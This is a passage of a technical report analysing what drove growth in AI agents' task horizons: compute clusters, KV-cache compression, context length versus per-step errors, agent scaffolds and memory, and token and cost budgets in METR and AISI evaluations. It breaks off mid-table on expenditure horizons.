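Nesov points out in the same discussion that low utilisation also makes estimates of training compute misleading. If a company gave pretraining and reinforcement learning equal time on its cluster, at 40% and 12% utilisation, reinforcement learning would take half the cluster's time but account for only 23% of the operations. Comparing models by training FLOP therefore understates how much hardware companies have put into reinforcement learning.

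### Three uses for a larger cluster

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval 4 to 6), or roughly 10,000-fold in total, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Larger clusters account for only part of this, since chips have become faster and companies train for longer. The length of training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year, which Epoch AI credits with about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. It expects runs to reach nine months around 2027, after which longer ones would no longer make economic sense.

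The largest sites have grown almost as fast. In September 2024, Colossus 1 in Memphis had the computing power of about 100,000 H100s. Colossus 2, now the largest site, has the power of 1.5 million. Epoch AI estimates that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Task horizons grew about twice as fast over the same period, so it is a coincidence that METR's original doubling time for horizons was also seven months.

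A large site also may not be a single large cluster. For example, SpaceXAI, Cursor and Anthropic all use Colossus 2. By power rather than computing speed, the largest site is the one Amazon operates for Anthropic in New Carlisle, at 1,037 megawatts compared with 946 for Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

The most obvious use for a bigger cluster is to train a bigger model. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, estimates the systems available for the largest pretraining runs in three different years. The last column of the table shows how long each system would take, at 40% utilisation, to perform the 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-6 Astra.

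| Year | System | Operations per second | Time for GPT-6 Astra's estimated compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 24,000 A100s | 7.2 × 10^18 | 10 years |
| 2024 | about 100,000 H100s | 1 × 10^20 | 9 months |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | 1.1 × 10^21 | 25 days |

A larger cluster was close to a requirement for training a model the size of GPT-6 Astra. The cluster that produced GPT-4 could not have trained it, and even a 2024 cluster would have needed the longest run that Epoch AI considers worthwhile. Actual training times would be longer, because reinforcement learning uses the chips less efficiently.

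A company can also use more chips to generate more training attempts, or longer ones. Extra attempts are easy to spread across a cluster, but longer ones are harder because the model generates each attempt's tokens one after another. At Nesov's 40 tokens a second, an attempt of 50,000 tokens takes about 21 minutes. If each update to the model has to wait for a new set of attempts, three months allow about 6,000 updates. An attempt of a million tokens takes about seven hours, which leaves time for only about 300 updates, and adding more servers of the same kind would not change this.

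Faster memory and faster connections would let models run faster. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* reports that the next chip, Rubin, has 288 GB of memory and 22 TB/s of bandwidth. It could read its full memory in 13 milliseconds, compared with 35 for a chip in the GB300 rack, which has nearly as much memory.

Fast connections between chips are especially important for mixture-of-experts models, whose parts are spread across many chips. Zhao and colleagues calculate that sending data between servers over an ordinary 400-gigabit network limits DeepSeek-V3 to about 67 tokens a second. The connections inside a GB200 rack are 18 times as fast and would raise the limit to about 1,200. They stress that the second figure is purely theoretical, and reading from memory would keep actual speeds well below it. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* also attributes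 the rack's strength with large mixture-of-experts models to the ability to spread their parts across dozens of chips without using the slower network.

The third use is running more experiments at once, which may have taken up the most hardware between 2023 and 2025. OpenAI's total computing power grew about 17-fold in those two years, from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s to 1.7 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Research and development used about half of it in 2025 and a larger share in 2024, when most research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. Epoch AI calculates that a million H100s could carry out dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at the same time.

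OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025, but GPT-5's final training run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's. So if the extra chips contributed to GPT-5's longer task horizon, they did so in other ways, such as through experiments.

### Shrinking the cache instead of adding memory

Companies did not depend on new hardware alone for longer contexts. Researchers have found ways to reduce every part of the cache formula.

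One of the first ways developers reduced the memory needed for context was to use fewer key-value heads. In the original Transformer, each attention head has its own keys and values. In grouped-query attention, several heads share a set. Qwen 2.5 72B has 64 attention heads but only 8 sets of keys and values, each shared by eight heads. Without this sharing, the keys and values for a 131,072-token context would take up 344 GB, more than the memory of two H200s, instead of 43 GB.

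DeepSeek's latent attention saves more memory by compressing the keys and values of all the heads in a layer into one short list of numbers. The model learns this compression during training. Zhao and colleagues compare the results at 2 bytes per number.

| Model | Parameters | Cache per token | Cache for 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 516 KB | 68 GB |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 72 billion | 328 KB | 43 GB |
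| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 70 KB | 9 GB |

DeepSeek-V3 is the largest of the three models but has the smallest cache. With each weight stored in 1 byte, the same H200 server has room for 46 full contexts of DeepSeek-V3 but only 10 of Llama 3.1 405B, purely because of the models' design.

Lower precision reduces the bytes per number. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that stores its main cache in 4-bit numbers, a quarter the size of 16-bit ones. The model also shares keys and values between layers, so fewer layers count in the formula. Some models store fewer tokens by keeping only a window of recent ones, but Zhao and colleagues warn that this weakens reasoning over long contexts.

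Sparse attention mainly saves time. The model uses only the most relevant cache entries, so the chip reads less and does less arithmetic for each new token. Sparse attention alone doesn't necessarily shrink the cache, because any entry might become relevant later.

DeepSeek's V4 models combine several of these methods. They merge the cache entries of neighbouring tokens, then apply sparse attention in some layers. With a million tokens in the context, V4-Pro needs 10% of the cache memory of the earlier V3.2 model and 27% of the arithmetic per token, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The company says this makes long-horizon tasks "more feasible", but the savings in memory and arithmetic are not evidence that the model completes longer tasks.

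These savings are at least as large as the gains from hardware. If V3.2 stores about as much per token as V3, V4-Pro's cache is around 47 times smaller than Qwen 2.5 72B's, while memory grew 21-fold from the H100 server to the GB200 rack. The comparison depends on the choice of models and machines, and closed models may use quite different methods. Still, much of the growth in context windows came from algorithms, not just from more GPU memory.

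### When the hardware arrived

Hardware can contribute to growth in time horizons only once it is running. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* points out that GB200 racks came out in 2024, but companies finished gigawatt-scale systems of them only in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's site in Abilene, which uses these racks, had no working capacity in June 2025 and the equivalent of about 130,000 H100s in late September. OpenAI had released o1, o3 and GPT-5 by then.

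Companies may have had fewer racks earlier, but the racks probably contributed little to the faster growth that began in 2024, since eight-chip servers were enough for it. The racks are a more plausible cause of progress in 2026, when they were available in large numbers and companies could use them to train larger models and generate longer attempts.

Even for 2026, the arithmetic doesn't show how many hours the new hardware added to the task horizon. If a rack generates 11 times as many training attempts per chip, the effect on the horizon depends on how much the model learns from each extra attempt. The arithmetic also doesn't show how well a model can use a million tokens of its earlier work.

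## Tests of context length and agent memory

Experiments have tested whether agents fail at long tasks because they cannot hold, or cannot use, enough of their earlier work. The results so far suggest that context windows stopped being the main limit around 2024. Agents often make mistakes while everything they need is still in the window. Better ways of tracking progress have raised success rates without changing the model, but those gains are small compared with the growth in time horizons.

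### Long contexts and long tasks

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, distinguishes context length, task length and long-term memory, which researchers often confuse. Context length is a property of the model, while task length is the number of decisions or actions a task requires. Long-term memory is a property of the whole system, and keeps information from one step or session available later. An agent can complete a long task with a short context window if its scaffold keeps good summaries, and a model can read a million tokens to answer a one-step question.

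Context windows and time horizons have both grown greatly since 2023, but at different times. The context windows in the table are the limits OpenAI and Anthropic published. All the horizons except GPT-4o's come from METR's enlarged task suite.

| Model | Release | Context window (tokens) | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 8,192 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128,000 | under 10 minutes |
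| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 200,000 | 60 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 200,000 | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 400,000 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 200,000 | 320 minutes |

The context window grew 16-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, while the task horizon less than tripled. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew more than fivefold with no increase in the window. Google previewed Gemini 1.5 Pro with a million-token window in February 2024, when the longest horizons were still only minutes.

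The early growth in context windows probably removed an obstacle. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Tencent trained to work in a Linux terminal. Late in training, its average attempt took about 21 turns and 18,000 tokens. GPT-4's original window could not have held half of that, while GPT-4o's could have held about seven such attempts.

A model's published context limit doesn't measure how well the model uses its context, and Claude Opus 4.5 may get much more out of 200,000 tokens than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. The comparison is therefore evidence against larger context windows as the cause of the recent growth in task horizons, but not against better use of a window of the same size.

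### How small errors limit long tasks

An agent can fail a long task without forgetting anything. Suppose it has to get every step right, and each step succeeds with probability *p* whatever happened before. It completes a task of *n* steps with probability *p*^*n*, so the length at which it has a 50% chance is

*n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*

This gives 69 steps if *p* is 99%, 138 if it is 99.5% and 693 if it is 99.9%. Halving the error rate doubles the number of steps without any added memory.

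In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula to explain why progress can look slow on short tests and fast on long tasks. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5% would barely change the score on a test of single steps, but it doubles the length of task the model can complete. Exponential growth in task length requires ever smaller gains in accuracy, although each halving of the error rate may be as hard as the one before.

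Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the same idea to METR's data, using minutes of human time in place of steps. If an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute that a person would need for a task, its success rate falls exponentially with task length, and its 50% horizon is its half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. Ord found that this rule fits the data well, which suggests that longer tasks contain more subtasks and that failing any one of them can end the attempt.

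Longer tasks usually require a person to know how to do more things, so human time may only be a rough count of those things and may not itself cause the failures. The failure rate would then be the share of subtasks that the agent has not learned to do, and horizons would grow as training covered more of them. On about two-thirds of METR's tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 either succeeded on every attempt or failed on every attempt, which partly fits this explanation. An equal risk of failure in every minute would have produced mixed results on nearly all of these tasks.

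A constant failure rate also predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is 3.1 times shorter than its 50% horizon, while Kwa and colleagues found a gap of four to six times. Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton fitted the curve

success rate = e^−(*t*/*s*)^*k*

where *t* is the human time of a task, *s* sets the overall scale and *k* sets how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls if *k* is lower. Hamilton's estimates for AI models were around 0.6, compared with 0.37 for people. Newer models had longer horizons because they failed less at every stage, while *k* hardly changed.

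However, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* proves that such a curve cannot show how the failure rate changes within a task. Suppose an agent gets 99% of steps right on half of its tasks and 90% on the other half, and these rates never change. It completes 63% of ten-step tasks and 47% of twenty-step tasks. If the failure rate were the same for all tasks, it would complete only 39% of the twenty-step tasks. The agent only seems to become more reliable as it goes on, because most of the longer tasks it completes are easy.

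Running each task several times can help separate these explanations. When the paper applied this method to METR's data, it found no evidence that failure rates fall during a task. For the five best models in the older of METR's two data releases, the results suggested that the rate rises, but this holds only if long tasks begin the same way as short ones.

It may be wrong to model a task as a chain of steps. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, similar to a chess player's rating. In the standard version of this model, an agent with rating *h* completes a task with rating *t* with probability *h*/(*h* + *t*). This is METR's own curve with *β* = 1, and it doesn't require errors to accumulate. It explains the data about as well as Ord's model, so horizon data alone can't show why agents fail more often at longer tasks.

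Real agents can also recover from errors. If an agent gets 99% of steps right and repairs half of its mistakes in time, only one step in 200 leaves a lasting error. Its 50% length rises from 69 steps to 138, just as if its accuracy had improved to 99.5%. Kwa and colleagues attribute part of the growth in horizons to better recovery. Memory could matter here because an agent that has lost the record of a failed fix may try it again.

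### Why accuracy falls during a task

Sinha and colleagues tested execution separately from planning and knowledge. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number, and then named one word per turn. The model had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. Except for the smallest, the models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. Larger models went more turns without a mistake, although the task required no extra knowledge.

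Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers and varied how many of the replacements were wrong. When all the earlier answers were correct, small models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so a longer context was enough to lower their accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed close to perfect in this case, but they also became less accurate when their history contained errors, and their accuracy fell further with more errors. A model trained to continue text in the most likely way may continue a series of mistakes with another mistake.

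Training models to reason before answering solved this problem. At turn 100, Qwen3 models in reasoning mode were equally accurate whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all correct. Reasoning also greatly increased how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six. DeepSeek-R1, a version of the same model trained to reason, managed more than 100, and GPT-5 managed 2,176.

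This kind of reliability is only part of what time horizons measure. Grok 4 could add 384 numbers in a turn, less than a fifth as many as GPT-5, but its time horizon on METR's original task suite was about 80% as long as GPT-5's.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* compares accuracy on the same steps in a short task and a longer one. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had to do a chain of simple calculations, each using the previous result. In the first experiment, it got the first 24 steps right in 87% of attempts when the task ended there, but in 72% when the task continued for another 24 steps.

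A later experiment traced most of this effect to the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added 144 tokens. On a second model, gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the effect, and asking for more steps also seemed to reduce accuracy. So few extra tokens cannot fill a modern context window, so a model can have trouble with a longer input well before the window is full. When the experimenters gave Qwen3-8B the correct halfway result and set the second half as a separate task, its error rate returned to the level of a short task.

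### Step count against context length

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tried to separate the effect of more steps from that of a longer context. Nine models attempted tasks of 2 to 32 operations under three conditions. The tasks included tracking account balances, following a variable through a series of changes and editing a string of characters.

| Condition | What the model received | Change in log-odds of success per doubling of steps | Odds at 32 steps, as a share of the odds at 2 |
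|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | One instruction per turn, with the full history | −0.44 | 17% |
| Compressed | One instruction per turn, with recent history and a carried-over record of the state | −0.69 | 6% |
| Padded | All instructions in a single prompt | −0.40 | 20% |

*The last column is calculated from the slopes.*

Shortening the context made the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) fall faster. Putting all the instructions in one prompt lowered success overall, but the rate of decline was statistically indistinguishable from that in the natural condition. Mittal concludes that the number of steps, not the length of the context, causes the decline.

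The first half of that conclusion has better support than the second. Adding irrelevant text while keeping the steps the same would have tested context length directly, but no condition did this. The compressed condition also removed some of the model's own earlier work, so it may have done poorly because useful information was missing. In Sinha and colleagues' addition task, removing the history helped models that did not reason, because it removed their old mistakes. An agent's performance may therefore depend more on which information it keeps than on how much.

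A fourth task required the models to follow a hidden chain by making tool calls. DeepSeek-V3 always succeeded with two or four steps, but its success rate fell to 67% with eight steps and 27% with 16. At a constant error rate per step, a model that succeeded 27% of the time with 16 steps would succeed only 72% of the time with four. Mittal also found that average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long attempts to 44% in the last third.

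These results are weak evidence about current agents because the models tested included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and DeepSeek-V3 was among the strongest. Mittal's projections for longer benchmarks are also unreliable. They combine an average accuracy of 61% per step with a success rate of 42% on eight-step tasks, but eight independent steps at 61% would give a success rate of about 2%.

### Forgetting information that is still in the window

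*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) examined failures in more realistic settings. It collected more than 3,100 attempts by GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet at increasingly long tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. Success held up at first and then dropped sharply. The drop came after only a few extra subtasks on websites, but later on operating-system and database tasks.

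The researchers used a language model to sort the failures into seven categories. In one, the agent lost information because it no longer fitted in the context window. In another, the agent ignored instructions that were still in the window. For example, an agent set a shopping filter to new products but, after a long search, put a refurbished one in the basket. A larger window could prevent the first kind of failure but not the second.

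These two categories, together with false assumptions, made up 27.5% of the failures. The other 72.5% came from planning errors, misread instructions, unnoticed changes in the environment and early mistakes that the agent built on. Planning and memory failures became more common as tasks grew longer. The exact shares are uncertain because the researchers compared the language model's labels with a person's on only 40 attempts.

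*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) describes a similar result from an earlier study of web agents. Success rates fell from 40–50% on short versions of tasks to below 10% when the same tasks came within a long interaction history, even though the necessary information was still in the context window. The agents mostly failed by losing track of the goal or getting stuck in loops.

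Wang and colleagues argue that stronger models alone are unlikely to solve these problems, but they tested only two models, and neither was the best available in 2026. In Sinha and colleagues' simpler task, larger models and reasoning had already solved two of the problems that looked like failures of memory.

### Changing how the agent keeps track of its work

When an agent's history no longer fits in the context window, its scaffold usually prompts the model to summarise it and continues from the summary. Yang and colleagues report that in one of their training runs, the requested summary was too long for the space available, and 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed. The scaffold then kept only a short fragment of the history. Agents repeated work they had already finished, the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30, and more attempts reached the time limit.

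This shows that a memory fault can cripple an agent even when the model and its context window stay the same. Yang and colleagues do not report success rates with and without the fault, so their result does not show how much a well-designed memory adds.

*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a scaffold that keeps a record of the task outside the model's context. A manager reads the record and sets one subtask, an executor carries it out with an empty starting context, and an auditor checks the result but can't change it. The manager marks work as finished only if the auditor has confirmed it. All three roles normally use the same model. The paper compared this system with the same model working alone, usually in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code.

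| Benchmark | Model | Success alone | Success with the new scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench (114 tasks using both screen and command line) | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 51.8% | 80.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 69.7% | 77.2% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (34 of its desktop tasks) | Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.6% | 35.3% |

In one WeaveBench task, the model without the new scaffold detected that a dialog box had stopped responding but kept returning to it for more than 400 steps. With the scaffold, the record listed the evidence still missing, and later executors collected it.

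Better records are only one possible reason for the gains. The auditor also catches mistakes, and Ma and colleagues did not test the record without the auditor. On WeaveBench, the new scaffold used 2.3 times as many tokens, so extra computation may have helped too. The OSWorld comparison is even weaker, because the model working alone used a different method of controlling the computer and the scores differ by five tasks.

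But extra computation can't fully explain the gains. On Terminal-Bench, success rose while token use fell by 24%. Claude Opus 4.7 also raised its average score on 17 WeaveBench game tasks from 0.68 to 0.81 while using about a third fewer tokens.

Other comparisons suggest that scaffolds can make a large difference. In Yang and colleagues' tests on Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.4 scored 54.8%, compared with 77.3% on the public leaderboard with OpenAI's coding tool. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 63.8% in their tests and 70.1% with Claude Code. But Yang and colleagues turned off explicit reasoning and limited agents to 60 turns, so the gaps reflect those settings as well as the scaffolds. When METR changed its scaffold in January 2026, o3's time horizon hardly changed.

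### Driver, precondition or bottleneck

METR's formula gives a rough way to convert the gains from Ma and colleagues' scaffold into time horizons. With *β* = 1, the odds of success on tasks of a given length are proportional to the horizon, so the gains would correspond to a horizon 1.5 times as long on Terminal-Bench, 2.1 times on OSWorld and 3.9 times on WeaveBench. These benchmarks mix tasks of different lengths and differ from METR's, so the figures are only a guide.

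These gains amount to between half a doubling and two doublings. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about 200-fold, or nearly eight doublings. Even if the half to two doublings came entirely from better memory, and METR's scaffolds had improved by as much over that period, memory management would explain at most about a quarter of the growth. The actual share is probably much smaller, since METR's change of scaffold had almost no effect.

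Models can also improve a great deal with the same memory. Yang and colleagues raised their model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 49.4% to 64.0% through further training. Both tests used the same 96,000-token context window and the same summary system.

Memory therefore looks more like a precondition for longer horizons than a driver of them. An agent needs enough space to work and a reliable way to carry its progress forward, but more space beyond that does little to stop it from making mistakes or ignoring what it has already read. A memory system becomes a bottleneck when it fails, as it did in Tencent's training run.

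Memory may have become more important in 2026. Agents that make fewer mistakes can work for longer before failing, so their histories are more likely to outgrow the context window. The controlled tests of context length used small or older models, and no test here includes a model with a horizon as long as GPT-6 Astra's work week. Chen and colleagues list separating the model's contribution from the scaffold's among the field's main unsolved measurement problems. Separating them would require running old and new models, each with both old and new memory systems, on tasks that take people days.

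## Whether longer horizons were bought with more computation per task

Time horizons might also have grown because newer agents use more tokens per task. Ord estimates in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025) that over seven years, the number of parameters in models grew 4,000-fold and the number of tokens they generate per task grew about 100,000-fold.

Longer tasks need more tokens, and no agent could have reached today's horizons on the token budgets that were enough for GPT-4. But newer models also do better than older ones on the same budget, and the cost of an agent's work has not clearly risen relative to a person's pay.

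### How METR sets its token limits

METR tries to measure the best a model can do, so it allows enough tokens for the success rate to level off, and staff check after the runs whether the model had enough. In November 2025, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest limit up to then, partly because OpenAI's interface made the scaffold use more tokens for each action. Increasing the budget beyond 5 million tokens made only a modest difference. The model's horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes.

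METR also plots each model's horizon against the tokens used or dollars spent. It uses existing runs instead of rerunning the model at each budget. For each budget, it counts every run that had not finished by that point as a failure. The curves rise and then flatten. Some tick upwards at the end because the scaffold sends the model a reminder to submit its work when its tokens are about to run out.

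The curves flatten at different heights, which is evidence against the idea that larger token budgets alone explain longer horizons. If they did, an older model with plenty of tokens would catch up with a newer one. However, Ord notes that o1 does better than o3 and GPT-5 when all three have few tokens, so the newer models' advantage depends on having enough tokens. METR warns against reading too much into such comparisons because models differ in their scaffolds and interfaces.

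### Ord's hourly costs

Ord asks whether costs have risen faster than horizons. If agents complete tasks three times as long each year and the cost per task also triples, they stay equally competitive with people. If costs rise faster than that, METR's trend describes what agents can do regardless of price, and affordable agents will fall further and further behind it.

Ord defines an agent's hourly cost as the cost of a task at its 50% horizon divided by the length of that horizon in human time. This figure can't be calculated from METR's total spending, because METR ran some models far past the point where extra tokens helped, so Ord used a chart published with METR's GPT-5 evaluation. The chart plots horizon against dollars per task on logarithmic axes.

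On those axes, all points with the same hourly cost lie on a line with a slope of 1. A model's hourly cost is lowest at the "sweet spot", where its curve just touches one of these lines. Past that point, each extra dollar adds less to the horizon. Ord places the "saturation point" where the curve's slope has fallen to a tenth of its value at the sweet spot, so that 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%. The hourly cost at the saturation point is the spending divided by the horizon.

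o3's hourly cost rises from $40 at its most cost-efficient task length to $350 at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Grok 4's rises from 40 cents to $13. A human software engineer costs at least $120 an hour. GPT-5 costs about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, which is roughly $10 and $240 per task. Making GPT-5's horizon 2.7 times as long therefore takes about 25 times as much money per task.

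Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, at both the sweet spot and the saturation point. Ord calls this "moderate evidence" that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and concludes that unsustainable growth in inference compute is driving part of METR's trend.

The sample was small, and Ord compared costs with horizons rather than release dates, without fitting a trend line. A bigger problem is that METR had priced o3 and GPT-5 at the rates of o1, an unusually expensive model. Ord suspects that their true costs were several times lower. A later METR chart that counts tokens instead of dollars puts OpenAI's models closer to the others, although longer horizons still go with higher token use.

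### What successful runs cost

A 2026 LessWrong reply to Ord estimated the cost of each run in METR's records from its token count and divided it by the cost of paying a person to do the same task. The comparison covered each model's successful runs on tasks about 0.8 to 1.3 times as long as its 50% horizon. These runs typically cost about 3% as much as human labour, and the ratio did not rise as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

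Failed attempts add to the cost of each success. If they cost the same as successful ones and someone can tell the two apart, an agent that succeeds half the time costs about 6% as much as human labour per success. When the author included failures, costs rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3, which spend heavily on attempts that fail, but hardly changed for most other models.

The reply also estimates how fast horizons would have grown if agents' spending were capped at a fraction of what a human would cost. It fits one curve for the chance that an agent solves a task of a given length and another for the chance that a solution stays within the cap. The product of the two is the chance of solving the task within the cap, and the affordable horizon is the longest task for which that chance is at least 50%. Since 2024, this horizon has doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether spending was unlimited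 or capped at as little as 1/32 of the human cost. The tightest caps exclude some models but lengthen the doubling time by at most about a tenth.

GPT-5's results show why the two methods give different results. Its median cost for successful runs on tasks of one to two hours was $1.29, but a plot of horizon against spending shows that its horizon reaches that range only with a budget of more than $10. For a 90-minute task, these figures imply hourly costs of 86 cents and at least $6.70, respectively.

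The gap arises because the plot applies one spending limit to every task, while the fitted horizon depends on results for tasks of all lengths. Under a low limit, expensive successes on long tasks count as failures. This lowers the fitted curve and shortens the horizon, even if the agent still solves two-hour tasks cheaply. Once the limit passes $10, most of the growth in GPT-5's horizon comes from successes on tasks of 4 to 16 hours.

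Suppose an agent always spends $1 for each hour a task would take a human, and its two-hour horizon depends partly on solving some eight-hour tasks. The spending limit must be at least $8 for those successes to count. Dividing $8 by the two-hour horizon gives $4 an hour, four times the agent's actual rate.

Across the models in the reply, this approach gives hourly costs 9 to 64 times as high as the median cost of successful runs. An error that varies this much could easily create or hide a trend. Ord's figures help show how large a budget METR needs to set before a model reaches its full horizon, but the run-by-run data are much better evidence of what typical work at that horizon costs.

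Agents may succeed mainly on tasks that happen to be cheap, which would make their work look cheaper than it is. The author checked for this at the 80% horizon, where models solve most tasks, and again found costs far below human pay and no upward trend. At that level, o1-preview and o1 were notably expensive, which would fit a one-time rise in spending when reasoning models first appeared, but two models are too few to establish this.

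Scaffolds also differed between models, and no available data compare the models on the same scaffold. The prices are approximate because METR's data give only total tokens, so the author assumed an even split between input and output. Some prices came from OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models, and its price for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was twice Anthropic's own. Overpricing an older model could hide a rise in costs, though only a modest one.

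Even with a constant ratio of AI cost to human cost, spending per task has grown as fast as the horizon. At 3% of the pay of someone who earns $120 an hour, a one-hour task costs $3.60 and a 12-hour task costs $43. A cap of 1/32 of the human cost likewise allows eight times as much spending on an eight-hour task as on a one-hour task. The reply therefore shows that horizons grew without a rise in spending per hour of equivalent human work, but not that they would have grown as fast on a fixed budget per task.

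Dollars are also an imperfect measure of computation, because the same money buys more of it each year. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts that running costs can be significant at first, but argues against Ord that they don't stay that way, because the price of any given capability falls quickly. However, in a survey of ways to measure agents, METR (2026) cites the finding in *The Price of Progress* that reaching the best performance available at a given time keeps requiring more money, even as older capabilities become much cheaper.

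### What a fixed token budget does to the trend

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured horizons with fixed numbers of tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) also examines the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 cybersecurity tasks. This minimum rises with the time a person takes to do the task, raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens.

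If this relationship holds over the whole range, the roughly 200-fold growth in horizon from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6 required about 40 to 200 times as many tokens per task. On one of the longest tasks, a simulated cyberattack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget under 30 million tokens.

AISI estimated 80% horizons on its cybersecurity tasks with limits of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens. For the best current models, the higher limit lengthened the horizon from about 2 hours to 14. Over the past year, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at the higher limit.

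Both trends are for a fixed token budget per task, so a rising budget can't explain either. With only 2.5 million tokens per task, horizons still grew about five-eighths as fast as they did with 50 million. The additional growth at 50 million tokens required both the larger budget and models that could use it well. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do.

The exact figures are uncertain. The longest task in AISI's suite takes a person 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation. AISI also reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the suite's longest tasks within 2.5 million tokens, which is hard to reconcile with a two-hour horizon at that budget. The general finding is better supported. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI's study with the security company Irregular, had already found higher success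 rates at larger budgets.

Extra tokens may improve results more in cybersecurity than in other work. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic much larger token budgets than evaluators had typically used, with the same scaffold throughout. They found that the gains differed greatly between benchmarks.

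| Benchmark | Typical token limit | Raised limit | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |

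The two software benchmarks most resemble METR's tasks, and their small gains fit METR's observation that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gained little beyond 5 million tokens. But both started with generous limits, and the researchers less than doubled them. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. These scores are also somewhat inflated, because an attempt counted as a success if any of up to 999 submitted answers was correct.

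McFadyen and colleagues also compared model generations on individual tasks, which tests more directly whether newer models do better by using more computation. They counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two of its attempts succeeded. On such tasks, newer models used significantly fewer output tokens on four of six benchmarks and showed no significant change on the other two. They also solved harder tasks, and they succeeded more consistently on every benchmark except HealthBench. Larger token budgets helped reveal these improvements, but newer models generally did not need more tokens for the same work.

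### The budget at which people become cheaper

Token limits matter less when an agent stops improving long before it has cost as much as a person. Some newer agents keep improving well past that cost, so a horizon measured at one budget describes them poorly. For such agents, METR (July 2026) proposed the expenditure horizon, the amount of money at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better choice only when the budget is below that amount.

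METR studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Participants had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR interviewed two leading contributors, had a language model estimate the effort behind each improvement, and concluded that a further 1% speedup takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500.

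Six models then worked on the problem alone, spending up to $10,000 each. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR retested them, so both models had expenditure horizons of zero. The other four had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a speedup of about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%. The dollar figures depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work.

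| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon | GPT-5.5's expenditure horizon |
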